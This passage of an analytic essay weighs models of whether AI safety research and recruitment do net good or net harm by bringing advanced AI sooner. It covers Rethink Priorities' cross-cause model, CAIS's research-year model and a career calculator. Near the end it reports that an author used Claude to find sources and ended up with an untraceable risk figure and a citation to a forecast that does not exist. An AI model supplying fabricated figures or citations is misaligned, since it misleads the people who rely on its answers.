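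Assuming that early research was mostly useless reduces the estimated loss from lost years, but it also means the movement gets no credit for that research. On the constant-size count, about 2,100 of the 6,350 researcher-years date from before 2021. Excluding them leaves about 4,300, less than half of the 10,000 needed in the example. The early researchers may have been valuable mainly because they trained and recruited the later ones.

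People who want more time for theory also reject the premise. One of them, writing in the same discussion, thought that OpenAI's releases had taken time from alignment theorists that extra researchers could not replace. In Soares's model, early years keep their full value as long as someone is working on the right long chunk of research. It is unclear whether anyone was, and the same failures that make early years look less valuable suggest that most people were not. Governments and the public could also have used the extra years, although few were paying attention before ChatGPT.

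### Whether worried founders run safer companies

The commenter who put the loss under 48 months said the world got several leading companies that at least claim to care about the problem "for the price of a few years". The commenter expected AI soon but still could not confidently call this a bad deal.

The model needs a third term to represent this. Suppose that general AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if an average company built it, and that the movement brought it forward by four years, with each lost year adding one percentage point of risk. If the companies the movement inspired have a 60% chance of building general AI first, they have to be a third safer than average to make up for the lost years (60% of 20% is 12 percentage points, and a third of that is 4). They have to be that much safer even after accounting for any extra pressure they put on one another.

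One critic who blamed OpenAI for 3 to 7 lost years still placed it at about the 90th percentile of the companies that might have existed instead. The critic credited its charter, unusual nonprofit structure and published safety plans, but did not think they were worth so many years. Habryka doubted Anthropic's plan to do advanced AI research so that it has influence when the technology becomes dangerous. He wrote that the plan depends on trusting the company's leaders, and that without that trust Anthropic just adds another competitor to the race.

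Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is a smaller example of the same trade, because the money bought a seat on the company's board. A defender of the grant argued that it would be well worth it if it made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. An opponent thought even a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus did good, but admitted that a decent counterargument could change their mind. If general AI was ten years away, a 0.1% speed-up is under four days, or about 100 microdooms at one point of risk per year, so a very small improvement in OpenAI's safety would offset it. The defender considered the money trivial compared with the employees the grant may have encouraged to join. If their work brought general AI forward by 6 months to 3 years, it added 0.5 to 3 points of risk at the same rate, but the defender thought their influence on the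 company had probably outweighed this.

Later events did not settle the argument. When OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to alignment in 2023, one reader considered the grant vindicated. Another replied that the promise covered the company's computing power in 2023, while the computing used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the promised amount would be under 0.1% of the company's total by 2027. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023, one commenter saw a substantial chance that the dismissal would prove a major blunder and a smaller chance that it would be among the best decisions ever. The commenter also worried that Altman would return and remove the directors who cared about safety. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

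### Credit and blame

In 2026, the dispute came up again in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a Coefficient Giving employee who urged more people to recruit and train others for the field. A commenter replied that, loosely speaking, earlier work of this kind had produced DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter wrote that the work had "probably been strongly net negative to date" if those companies count, but that it was not clear that they should.

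Three years after closing the office, Habryka found that conclusion plausible but not obvious. Anyone who counts harms so broadly has to count benefits just as broadly. He thought the movement's public record of having worried about AI early, for altruistic reasons, might outweigh the harm from the speed-up. He also expected recruitment to be harmful when it mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI, and helpful when it puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately.

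Another participant agreed about the accounting and added that a world without the movement would have faced the danger "more blindly". This affects the model's structure as well as its inputs, because the harm term should use the value of an extra year in a world where AI arrives later and nobody has given an early warning. If direct effort there were a hundred times smaller, researchers would contribute almost none of a year's value, and most of the rest would have to come from governments and companies that had heard fewer warnings. The model overstates the harm if it takes the risk per year lost from the present world, where a thousand people would use the extra time. If a year without the early warning is worth half as much, the field's work to date offsets 8 to 15 months instead of 4 to 8.

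The same participant expected future recruitment to speed up AI much less than the early movement did, because the industry already has enormous resources. That seems right for time lost, because a new programme can't draw attention to a technology that everybody is already watching. But with diminishing returns, each new researcher may also reduce risk less than an early recruit did.

### What evidence could narrow

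Better records could reduce the uncertainty about the field's labour from a factor of two or more to perhaps a few tens of percent. Organisations know how many people they employed each year. Surveys could cover what researchers would have done without a particular programme, as well as which programmes influenced them, though people are not very good at answering such questions.

Researchers can partly study how much time was lost through particular inventions. Christiano cited side-by-side comparisons in which a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF was only modestly better than one trained on selected examples. Habryka pointed to an early Microsoft chatbot, which he believed had been released without RLHF and was too erratic to sell. Controlled comparisons could show how much of a product's appeal comes from the training method. Historians could also record how long competitors took to match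 each advance. Google released a chatbot about four months after ChatGPT, but it was responding to ChatGPT, so the gap is a poor estimate of how long Google would have waited if OpenAI had not existed.

The founding of the companies is harder to assess. Interviews with early investors and employees might show who would have supported a general AI company without the movement's arguments, and studies of past progress could separate the contribution of hardware from that of ideas. Such evidence might rule out an effect of 40 years or of a few days, but it probably couldn't distinguish one year from four.

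Risk per year lost remains the hardest input to estimate. Even if everyone accepted 6,350 researcher-years at one microdoom each, the break-even loss would range from nearly five years at the lowest value calculated earlier (0.13% per year) to about ten weeks at the highest (3.2%).

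## Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

The calculations so far derive the harm of safety work from the time lost to it. A modeller can also enter a probability that a project backfires, without specifying how. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that compares ways of doing good, did this in the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model it released in 2023. The model compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk in one unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. It reports the DALYs a project averts per $1,000 spent.

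### From inputs to years of life

The user sets a distribution for each input or keeps the default. The software then makes 150,000 draws, sampling each input independently.

For a project on existential risk, each draw begins with a random event that determines whether the project helps, does nothing or backfires. If the project helps or backfires, it lowers or raises the yearly risk of catastrophe for a few decades at most. Further random events determine whether a catastrophe happens. In most draws, humanity survives with or without the project, or dies out with or without it, and the draw has a value of zero. If the project changes whether humanity survives, the value includes all the years of life that would follow survival, counted as a gain if the project prevents extinction and as a loss if it causes it. The model also counts smaller catastrophes that kill many people without ending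 the species.

The total years of life depend on how long humanity lasts and how far it spreads. The user sets a yearly extinction risk for each of several future eras. By default, the count stops after 1,000 years, and the Earth's capacity limits the population. If the user allows a longer future, people eventually leave the solar system and settle space at a constant speed in every direction. The settled volume then grows with the cube of both speed and time, so total years of life grow with the cube of speed and roughly the fourth power of time.

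A simpler model would multiply the benefit by the project's chance of success. The mean would be the same, but the user would not see how often the effort is wasted, which Rethink Priorities wanted to show to donors who dislike risk. Because Rethink Priorities' model instead simulates success or failure in each draw, nearly all the draws are zeros, which makes the mean much harder to estimate.

### The default AI projects

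The tool included two preset AI projects, a small one and a "megaproject" costing at least $8 billion. They have different default probabilities of having any effect.

| | Small AI project | AI megaproject |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Good effect | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Bad effect | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Size of harm relative to benefit | 30% | 30% |

In both cases, a project that has an effect has a 70% chance of doing good and a 30% chance of doing harm. If *g* is the chance of good and *h* is the size of the harm relative to the benefit, the mean effect of such a project is

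$$g-(1-g)\,h=0.7-0.3\times0.3=0.61$$

of a full benefit. Including the projects that do nothing, the mean is 0.022 of a full benefit for the small project and 0.016 for the megaproject. The chance of doing nothing has no influence on the sign.

The mean turns negative if the harm is more than 2.3 times the benefit, or if the chance of doing good is below 23%, with the other input held fixed in each case. These are wide margins, but smaller changes to both inputs together also make the mean negative. If the harm is as large as the benefit, a project needs a better than even chance of doing good for the mean to be positive.

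The model's defaults are far more favourable to safety work than the worked two-term model. They put the mean harm at 13% of the mean benefit, compared with 177% in the two-term model. To reach 177% with a 70% chance of a good effect, a bad effect would have to be about four times as large as a good one. The model doesn't derive the 30% chance of a bad effect from lost time or any other mechanism. A member of the team described the defaults as colleagues' best guesses, made by a process that "wasn't always principled or systematic".

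### Runs that disagree about the sign

When the user allows a long future, the estimated mean changes sign from one run of 150,000 draws to the next. Rethink Priorities found that the estimate stabilizes only after billions of draws. The default settings imply a positive mean, so every negative estimate is due to sampling error. More computing can fix this source of sign instability, but not the others described earlier.

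A reader explained the instability by counting the draws in which a project changes whether humanity goes extinct. If the project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, a run of 150,000 draws contains perhaps zero to three of these. The whole estimate then depends on those few draws, and in one of them the project may cause extinction instead of preventing it.

In the tool's text, the small AI project reduces "absolute existential risk by a factor between 0.000001 and 0.000055". Multiplying by 150,000 gives 0.15 to 8 pivotal draws. But the same sentence in the text for another project begins "Assuming that the intervention does succeed", so the range seems to apply only when the project has an effect. That happens in 3.6% of draws, which would lower the count to between 0.005 and 0.3.

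Results for the megaproject suggest the same thing. The sentence about success gave a range of 0.001 to 0.05, which is large enough that it probably belonged to the megaproject. If this were an absolute reduction that already allowed for failure, more than 1% of draws would be pivotal, but a user who ran the megaproject found an effect in fewer than 0.4%. The true count could be lower still, because Rethink Priorities says elsewhere that it measures effectiveness as a proportional cut in yearly risk. If the range is such a cut and the total risk is 10%, all these counts fall by another factor of ten.

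The next table shows roughly how many draws each project needs before the mean is two standard errors above zero. The estimates treat the ranges as lognormal 90% intervals for an absolute reduction that applies only when the project has an effect. The last column also assumes that the speed of space settlement spans a tenfold range, so the size of the future spans a thousandfold range.

| Project | Pivotal draws in 150,000 | Draws needed, future of fixed size | Draws needed, thousandfold range |
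|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI project | 0.07 | 15 million | 1.2 billion |
| AI megaproject | 46 | 22,000 | 1.8 million |

If every future is equally large, seven pivotal draws are enough. If their sizes vary a thousandfold, a run needs about 550, because a single draw with a very large future can outweigh dozens of others. The team similarly explained that a 1% difference in the rate of expansion makes a huge difference over 50,000 years, so the sign of the mean tends to follow the sign of the most extreme draw. If a quarter of effects are backfires, about a quarter of runs should be negative. With the default AI projects, the share is closer to a ninth, because a backfire raises the risk by only 30% as much as a success lowers it.

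The small project has a problem that is harder to notice, because its results can look steady. About 94% of runs contain no pivotal draw, so nearly all of them leave out the same rare event and include only the smaller catastrophes. Something like this happened to a reader testing a small project on biological risks. The reader raised the expansion speed to 90% of the speed of light and extended the future to 100 million years, but never saw more than about 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. The team replied that the run had probably included catastrophes but no extinctions. When the team raised the probability of extinction, the results became very large.

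The reader who counted pivotal draws also suggested fixing the problem by calculating the project's effect on extinction risk exactly and using the 150,000 draws only for the value of avoiding extinction. Every draw would then be informative. With the thousandfold range in the table, the standard error of that value would be about 2% of its mean. The sign would be known without sampling, because it is the sign of 0.61.

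### Extreme values

Even with the default limit of 1,000 years, a small share of draws accounts for most of the average. In one user's run, the AI megaproject averted a mean of 154 DALYs per $1,000, compared with 719 for chicken welfare campaigns and 21 for the charity evaluator GiveWell's recommendation standard. The megaproject's mean fell to 27 without the most extreme 0.1% of results and to zero without the most extreme 1%.

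Rethink Priorities was surprised to find the same pattern, in a weaker form, in less speculative projects. Some results were too extreme to fit on its charts but accounted for a large percentage of the expected value. The ends of the input ranges therefore matter greatly, as in the earlier worked models. For existential risk, the time until extinction and the speed of expansion matter most. If a user allows even a small chance of fast expansion, the expected value becomes enormous.

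However, a wrong guess about the size of the future doesn't change the sign of the mean. If futures are a million times larger than the user assumed, the benefit and the harm both grow a millionfold, and the mean is still 0.61 of a full benefit. But the guess can change whether safety work ranks above or below a project whose benefits end within a few decades.

### When backfires and large futures go together

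The size of the future cancels out only if it is independent of the chance of backfire. The software draws every input independently, which Rethink Priorities warned may be decisive. If projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity could settle space quickly, their expected value might be "massively negative".

Let *V* be the value of the future and let *g* vary from world to world. With *h* fixed at 0.3, the mean is positive only if

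$$\frac{E[V g]}{E[V]}>\frac{0.3}{1.3}=23\%.$$

The left side is the average chance of doing good, with each world weighted by the value of its future. Suppose 10% of worlds have a future worth 1,000 units and the rest have a future worth one unit. The large futures hold 99% of the expected value. If an effective project has a 20% chance of doing good in those worlds and a 76% chance in the others, its overall chance is still 70%. But its mean effect is a loss of 3.4 units, compared with a gain of 62 if the chance were 70% in every world. If the project always backfired in the large futures, the loss would be about 29 units.

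Correlation has more influence here than in the two-term model, because the value of the future multiplies both the benefit and the harm.

There are reasons to expect some correlation, though its direction is unclear. Very capable AI systems would probably speed up space settlement, and safety techniques that work on weaker systems might give false confidence about very capable ones, which would produce the dangerous correlation. But very capable systems might also greatly help with safety research, which would make success more likely in the same worlds. Rethink Priorities didn't claim to have found a critical correlation, and thought the independent version might be the best available until somebody proposes a specific correlation.

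### Donors who dislike risk

The tool also recalculates results for donors who have several kinds of risk aversion instead of maximising expected value. For the AI megaproject, these results ranged from −56 to 154 DALYs per $1,000. Another user found that nearly all the alternative results were negative, and concluded that reducing uncertainty about the sign deserves more attention.

A member of the team chose a moderate level of risk aversion using intuition and a Twitter poll about choosing between saving 10 lives for certain and taking a chance on saving 1,000. Someone who maximises expected lives saved takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. About a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance above 5%, and the team used that as its guide.

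Rethink Priorities used several versions of risk-weighted expected utility, a theory in which a donor gives a small chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability. A person who is indifferent at 5% gives that chance a weight of 1%. One simple rule with this property replaces a probability *p* with *p*<sup>1.54</sup>. The rule has the following effects when applied to the megaproject's apparent range, assuming all futures are equally valuable.

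| Outcome | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Project prevents extinction | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Project causes extinction | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 19,000 |

This rule gives success a weight about 80 times smaller than its probability and the backfire a weight about one and a half times its probability. The harm therefore outweighs the benefit sixteenfold, although success is nearly eight times as likely. The low chance of success hurts the project more than the backfire does, because the rule penalises small chances of success so heavily.

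A donor could reasonably object that lowering the probability of extinction is worthwhile even if humanity would have survived anyway. On that view, the project has a 1.9% chance of lowering the risk and a 0.8% chance of raising it by 30% as much. Under the same rule, the harm still counts for about 1.7 times as much as the benefit. The project would pass if the possible increase in risk were less than 18% of the possible reduction.

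A related study by the same team applied these ideas to twelve hypothetical projects, each costing $100 million, and counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. All twelve had a positive expected value. Seven had a 45% chance of raising the risk if they had any effect, and all seven became net negative for a donor with a slight aversion to wasting money or causing harm. The other five had only a 10% chance of raising the risk if they had any effect, and they stayed positive under small to moderate aversion. When the study scored changes in risk instead of catastrophes, some of the riskier projects were no longer net negative. The cross-cause model's default AI projects have a 30% chance of harm if they have an effect, which is between the 10% and 45% for the two groups. But they are much less likely to have an effect than the hypothetical projects, which had at least a 20% chance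 of one.

Other donors mainly want to avoid terrible outcomes for the world, whoever causes them. This makes work on existential risk more valuable to them, because extinction is one of those outcomes. Risk aversion therefore counts against a project only if the donor is averse to wasting money or doing harm, or distrusts projects whose effect on the risk is uncertain.

### The value of lowering extinction risk

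A companion study replaces sampling with direct calculation. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, adds up the value of each future year, multiplied by the probability that humanity survives to enjoy it:

$$E(w)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\prod_{j=1}^{t}(1-r_j).$$

Here *r*<sub>*j*</sub> is the extinction risk in year *j*, *v*<sub>*t*</sub> is the value of year *t* and *T* is the last year. A project multiplies the risk by 1 − *f* for some number of years, and its value is the resulting change in *E*(*w*).

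If the effect lasts one year, the formula gives a gain of *f r*<sub>1</sub>/(1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>) times *E*(*w*). When risk and value are the same every year, this simplifies to *f* times the value of one year. The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk leaves more to remove but also makes the future shorter. In this simple case, believing that extinction is very likely gives no extra reason to value a given proportional cut. Lowering the risk is worth far more if risk is high now but will later fall, as the "time of perils" view holds.

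In one example, the yearly risk is 0.22% for a century and 0.01% afterwards, and the universe lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of the world at its present value.

Muñoz Morán covered 20 combinations of risk and growth. If a project's effect lasts at most 50 years, a 0.01% proportional cut in risk is worth between one ten-thousandth of a year and two billion years at present value. The low figure comes from constant risk and value, and the high one from a time of perils with value that grows as the cube of time.

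The framework allows *f* to be negative, and Muñoz Morán gives the example of a project that makes nuclear war more likely by causing political instability. But his calculations cover only projects that do no harm. They are easy to extend because small reductions and increases in risk have almost equal and opposite effects. In the five-year example, raising the risk by half loses about 28.5 years. A project with a 70% chance of doing good, as in the cross-cause model, and a potential harm 30% as large as the benefit therefore gains about 17 years on average. The same inputs leave about 61% of the benefit in each of the 20 combinations. The range of 20 trillion to one affects how much a donor should spend on a project with a positive average effect, but it isn't evidence that the average effect is positive.

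All of the values he calculated are finite because the risk never falls to zero. One critic pointed out that a permanent risk of 0.01% a year gives humanity about a 1 in 10<sup>43</sup> chance of surviving another million years, and thought this amounted to assuming that a lasting advanced civilisation is impossible. Another showed that if the long-run risk is uncertain and might be arbitrarily close to zero, the expected value can be infinite. A project that might either save or destroy such a future would then have an infinite expected benefit minus an infinite expected harm, which is undefined, and the average of the draws might keep changing sign even after billions of draws.

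### Criticism and later versions

Many readers of the cross-cause model questioned its defaults. One was surprised that preventing natural disasters was about as cost-effective in the model as the AI projects, though natural extinction risk is widely considered tiny. The team replied that much of the value came from preventing smaller disasters, and agreed that people should put "very little trust" in the defaults. It had wanted to supply well-supported numbers but could not agree on them. Another reader warned that users would keep the defaults anyway, especially the funders Rethink Priorities most hoped to influence. The team accepted this and suggested offering several sets of defaults for different views.

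Some readers thought a project with $8 billion should have more than a 3% chance of having any effect. The team doubted that money alone could solve alignment, since the problem might be too hard for any budget or so easy that extra money isn't needed, and persuading developers to adopt a solution would also be hard. But it conceded that a few billion dollars would probably change things, so the chance of an effect should perhaps be higher and the chance that the effect is good lower. Lowering the chance that an effect is good moves the project closer to the 23% break-even value. A reader also noticed that the megaproject was less likely to have an effect than the small project, and expected it to be more likely both to succeed and to backfire. The team agreed with that reasoning.

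Another critic said the defaults undervalue the future by a factor of more than 10<sup>20</sup>, because they leave out most of what an advanced civilisation could do with the resources of many galaxies, and suggested valuing survival at 10<sup>70</sup> happy lives. The team agreed that the model underestimates the future, but said users can raise the expansion speed and the population around each star. Another reader objected that reaching 10<sup>70</sup> lives would require an almost unimaginably low extinction risk for a very long time, and that people rarely consider such small probabilities as carefully as they consider large payoffs. With values this large, the choice of horizon determines whether safety work beats every other cause, but the sign of its estimated effect still depends on the inputs for good and harm.

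The model also leaves out some ways safety work could matter. It assumes that a project changes risk for a few decades, whereas a well-aligned superintelligence might lower risk permanently. It doesn't cover permanent bad outcomes short of extinction, such as a lasting dictatorship. The team suggested representing aligned AI by setting the risk very low after the next century, but acknowledged that the model can't represent changes in the quality of the long-run future. Users also can't enter time lost directly, so someone who thinks safety work brings AI sooner has to convert that belief into a chance of backfire and a size of harm.

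A reader asked why the model used random sampling when much of it multiplies a few variables together and could be solved exactly. The team answered that sampling works for almost any model structure, and that the different risk eras and the distinction between catastrophe and extinction would complicate an exact solution. One of the programmers had the same question while building the model, but the team lacked the time to write reliable numerical methods. After the launch, he wrote exact and numerical methods in his spare time. They passed a wide range of tests, but he had not tried them on the cross-cause model, because much of its code is written for distributions stored as lists of samples.

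Soon after the launch, the team said that it would let users choose the number of draws, up to billions, and that it was working on calculating results directly where possible.

Rethink Priorities later built a Cross-Cause Prioritization model, which supports its Cross-Cause Fund and a donor tool called Donor Compass. According to the fund's announcement, the model evaluates funds instead of individual projects, based on the marginal cost-effectiveness of the work each fund supports. Rethink Priorities lists remaining difficulties, including how to estimate the effect of extra money in each cause, how much money each cause can absorb, and how far uncertainty about transformative AI should change the assessment of all of them.

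## Two models with no term for harm: research years and careers

Rethink Priorities gave every AI project in its model a chance of backfiring. Many other models leave that possibility out, so their results can show how much good safety work does but can't show it doing harm. Two examples are the models of training and outreach programmes that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, published in 2023, and Hazem's 2026 career calculator.

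### The research year

CAIS wanted to compare programmes as different as a high-school fellowship and a conference social event, so it measured them in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), or research years for short. It did not estimate how much each programme lowers the risk of catastrophe, because that would require strong assumptions about how research makes AI safer. One research year is 2,000 hours of work, done now and at peak productivity, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling an AI system.

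Weights convert other kinds of work into this unit. An hour of a professor's research counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or a PhD student's counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour. Research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model) counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness, and research on making AI systems averse to gaining power counts 100 times as much. Topics that CAIS considers barely relevant count zero.

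Over a career, one participant produces

$$s\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,v(t)\,g(t)\,d(t)\,\ell(t)\,dt$$

research years. Here *s* is the weight for the type of researcher, *a* is ability, *h* is the share of a full working year spent on research and *v* is the relevance of the topic. Productivity relative to its peak is *g*, the discount for later research is *d*, and *ℓ* is the probability that the person still works in AI. CAIS calculates this with and without the programme, takes the difference and multiplies it by the number of participants.

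### One programme worked through

The programme with the best result is a social at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that cost about $5,200. Average attendance in the model is 312. A reader who examined the code found that the social raises the average relevance of an attendee's research from 0.206 to 0.257. CAIS's intermediate results imply that the average attendee counts as about 2.2 scientists, because many are professors. At CAIS's discount rate of 20% a year, 60 years of future work are worth about 4.5 years of present work. Multiplying 312 people by 2.2, by the relevance gain of 0.051 and by 4.5 years gives roughly 160 research years. CAIS's figure is 150, and the allowances for productivity and for people leaving AI should explain most of the difference.

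That is about half a research year per attendee, which the reader found surprisingly high for a social. The code appeared to credit 103 attendees with a gain of 0.2 each and then average the total over 400 people instead of 312. Using 312 throughout would raise the benefit by 28%, but the source of the 103 and the 0.2 matters more. CAIS said it had asked people with experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after, and had then applied its own relevance weights. It admitted that this process was far from perfect and hoped to survey participants in future.

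CAIS also argued that comparisons between the programmes for professionals depend little on these guesses, because the assumed effects on relevance differ only about twofold, while the cost per participant differs about twentyfold. A critic replied that the true effects might differ by much more, and that nobody had given a reason to think otherwise.

### Results from 4.7 to 29,000

| Programme | Cost | Research years | Research years per $1M |
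|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for high-school students, with a scholarship) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS (CAIS's summer course for undergraduates) | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
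| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize contest) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social comes out about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas, mainly because it costs about $15 per person. CAIS didn't conclude that it should spend everything on socials, which are hard to expand. CAIS also modelled the workshop with $75,000 less prize money and got 250 research years instead of 360. The last $75,000 therefore buys about 1,500 research years per million dollars, less than half the workshop's average rate.

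CAIS had not discussed the inputs for Atlas with Atlas's main organisers, who were too busy. It tried to compensate by choosing optimistic values where it was very unsure.

The relevance weights matter as much as the costs. A hypothetical contest on power aversion has a smaller prize fund than the trojan contest but a relevance weight of 100 instead of 10, and it produces 490 research years instead of 26. CAIS estimated that switching between two plausible views about relevance could change a programme's impact a thousandfold. Changes to wages, fixed costs or graduates' job prospects usually changed the results by less than a factor of three, although higher labour costs could leave the social with no money for attendees.

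### Research now or research later

The research discount rate is the fraction of its value that a research year loses if it starts next year instead of today. CAIS set it at 20% and thought 30% was also plausible. Its main reason was that new research topics often grow exponentially, so early work attracts later researchers. CAIS thought interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, might now have 20% more people if it had begun a year earlier. Advanced AI arriving soon would be another reason for a high rate.

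An undergraduate starting the third year of a degree would finish a PhD in about eight years. At a 20% annual discount, a research year at that point is worth 0.8⁸, or 0.17 of one today. Others argue that the best safety research will need more advanced systems and better concepts. If research becomes 20% more valuable with each year of delay, a research year in eight years is worth 1.2⁸, or 4.3 of one today. The two values for the same student's research year differ 26-fold. CAIS replied that people will probably build general AI from systems like today's, so studying current systems is already useful.

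Several rankings depend on this choice. Before CAIS adjusts for productivity, people leaving AI and the discount, the undergraduate stipends produce 18,000 research years per million dollars and the trojan contest 5,500. After these adjustments, the contest produces 390 and the stipends 340. Among the student programmes, the student group ranks first at very high discount rates because it includes PhD students who will soon do research. At very low rates, it ties for last and the stipends become the best programme of all, although the social beats them by a factor of 85 at the default rate. The order among the three programmes for professionals never changes.

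These are all ranking reversals. A discount rate can't make a positive number of research years harmful, but it can change the sign of the result in a model that subtracts harm. The 500 recruits in the two-term model would each work for ten years, for a total of 5,000 researcher-years. With a 20% annual discount, that work is worth only 2,000 researcher-years today, and the expected loss grows from 0.47 to 0.84 percentage points. If later research is worth 20% more each year, the same work is worth about 14,200 researcher-years, and the programme has an expected gain of 0.64 points.

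The discount rate also strongly affects an estimate in the discussion of *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an evaluation of a programme for new researchers. The first estimate, using CAIS's method, was 333 research years per million dollars. A 20% discount rate shrinks ten years of work to about 4.5, and counting only half of the participants as scientists halves the result, leaving about 75. If participants also took three years to enter the field, the figure would fall by another half.

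### Questions about ability

CAIS gave the average participant an ability of about 1.1 in Atlas, 1 for the stipends and 0.9 in MLSS. One reader asked how it had chosen these numbers, and which important inputs reflected CAIS's own views and which reflected evidence such as surveys.

Another reader couldn't see how one scientist could do 84 research years of work in one year. CAIS explained that this hypothetical scientist is ten times as able as average and works on trojans, which count tenfold. That gives 100, which the discount and a slight productivity adjustment reduce to 84. The PhD student also starts from 100 a year, but half productivity and a tenth of a scientist's weight reduce that to 5. Five years of this, with about half the value lost to discounting, come to roughly 12, and more precise inputs give the published 8.7.

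A third reader looked for the tenfold ability in CAIS's published code and found ability set to 1 in every parameter file. The scientist's 84 research years can only be right with the factor of ten, so the code presumably applies it elsewhere. If the scientist had only average ability, the grant would produce about 17 research years per million dollars and fall from fifth place in the table to eighth. With an ability of 20 instead of 10, the grant would tie with the stipends. CAIS's comparison between running programmes and simply paying researchers therefore depends on how good it assumes those researchers are.

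### Where harm could enter

The CAIS model subtracts only the research that people would have done anyway. A programme can therefore score below zero only by moving people from more relevant to less relevant research. Work that brings advanced AI closer counts as zero, like research on any other irrelevant topic.

Allowing negative relevance weights would make the results fragile. The social's whole benefit comes from raising average relevance by 0.051. It would be enough to cancel this gain if two average attendees out of 312 switched entirely to research that is as harmful as trojan research is useful, with a weight of −10. The positive result is fragile too, because the benefit is no larger than if two attendees had switched to trojan research.

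A harm term would probably count most against the student programmes. A course or fellowship for students may bring in people who would otherwise have chosen another career, and some of them will end up building more capable systems. People at a NeurIPS social already work in machine learning, so the event adds few people to AI. If each research year brought AI closer by the same amount in every programme, adding a harm term would not change the ranking unless every programme did net harm. It would then be reasonable to leave harm out if the aim were only to divide a fixed budget among similar programmes.

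Converting to microdooms gives a rough idea of how large the harm would have to be to cancel the benefit. If a research year removes one microdoom and AI arriving a year sooner adds one percentage point of risk, the social breaks even if it brings AI five and a half days closer, and Atlas if it brings AI about 38 hours closer. Christiano estimated that several years of his work on language models had brought AI a few days closer. The social, a single evening at a conference, is very unlikely to have that large an effect. A 38-hour effect is easier to imagine for Atlas, a $9 million programme that recruits talented teenagers, though it would still be large.

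### Taylor's table

In 2022 Jordan Taylor published a forerunner of Hazem's calculator, a table of the expected value of a career in AI safety for people with different opinions about AI and the long-term future. Taylor found that the career looks tremendously valuable unless a person is confident of several things at once, for example that the field will have plenty of staff, its work will almost certainly be useless, and humanity will soon die out anyway.

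Taylor originally divided the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution, and that a newcomer adds less. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage. Taylor added a correction for this.

Taylor had also written that safety research was unlikely to have unforeseen harms large enough to outweigh its benefits. Another commenter listed ways it might. Researchers tend to speak well of their field and their employers, which can make decision-makers feel safer than they are. Fixing small failures can prevent the accidents that would have led society to prepare for larger ones. Researchers who want recognition may publish dangerous ideas.

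Taylor then accepted that the harms might outweigh the benefits, but argued that they would have to be very bad to do so, given what is at stake. That argument does not work if the harms also raise the chance of extinction, because the size of the future then cancels out of the comparison, as it does in Rethink Priorities' model.

### Hazem's career calculator

Hazem's calculator is a spreadsheet in which the user picks a single value for each input from a list, so it involves no random draws. It multiplies the risk reduction that one person causes by the number of people at stake and by the cost of saving a life through donations. Written out for a small addition to a large field, this is

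$$\text{value}=P\times k\times\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{q}{Q}\right)\times c\times N\times C.$$

| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| *P*, probability of AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| *k*, cut in risk per doubling of research | 5% |
| *q*, the person's quality-adjusted years | 1.7 |
| *Q*, the field's total | 15,000 |
| *c*, share that nobody else would have done | 30% |
| *N*, people at stake | 90 billion |
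| *C*, cost per life saved | $4,000 |

The 1.7 years come from a working life of 3.6 years, which ends when general AI arrives around 2033. Hazem counts the first two years at 30% of an average researcher's output and the rest at 70%, based on a study of Norwegian universities. The 90 billion people include future generations, given a 2% chance per generation that something other than AI causes human extinction and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent.

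With these defaults, the formula gives about $6.6 million, but Hazem reports $13.6 million. The published figure matches a different calculation, which credits the person with an equal share of what the field achieves over about three doublings. If the spreadsheet does that, it repeats the mistake the commenter found in Taylor's table, which was to use the average contribution.

Hazem then asks how much the student would have to donate to do as much good. If general AI arrives soon and goes well, it will end poverty and save most of the children the donations would have saved, so Hazem counts a donation at about 74% of its face value. Dividing $13.6 million by 0.74 and by 3.6 years gives the headline result of $5.1 million a year.

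Hazem ran two sensitivity tests. Lowering the probability of catastrophe to 0.38%, the figure from a group of forecasters with strong records, reduced the result to roughly $2.5 million a year, as the formula implies. Hazem reports that lowering *k* from 5% to 3% reduced the result to $1 million. This can't be right, because the result is proportional to *k* and should be about $3.1 million. A *k* of 1% would give $1 million.

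In May 2026, Hazem corrected the post by replacing the 0.75% with Samotsvety's real estimate, 25%, which raises the result from $5.1 million to about $170 million a year. Hazem had used the language model Claude to find sources and could not say where 0.75% had come from. The post also cited a Samotsvety forecast from January 2026 that doesn't exist. Hazem left the post unchanged below the correction and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, but still endorsed the post as evidence that the minimum impact of a safety career is very high.

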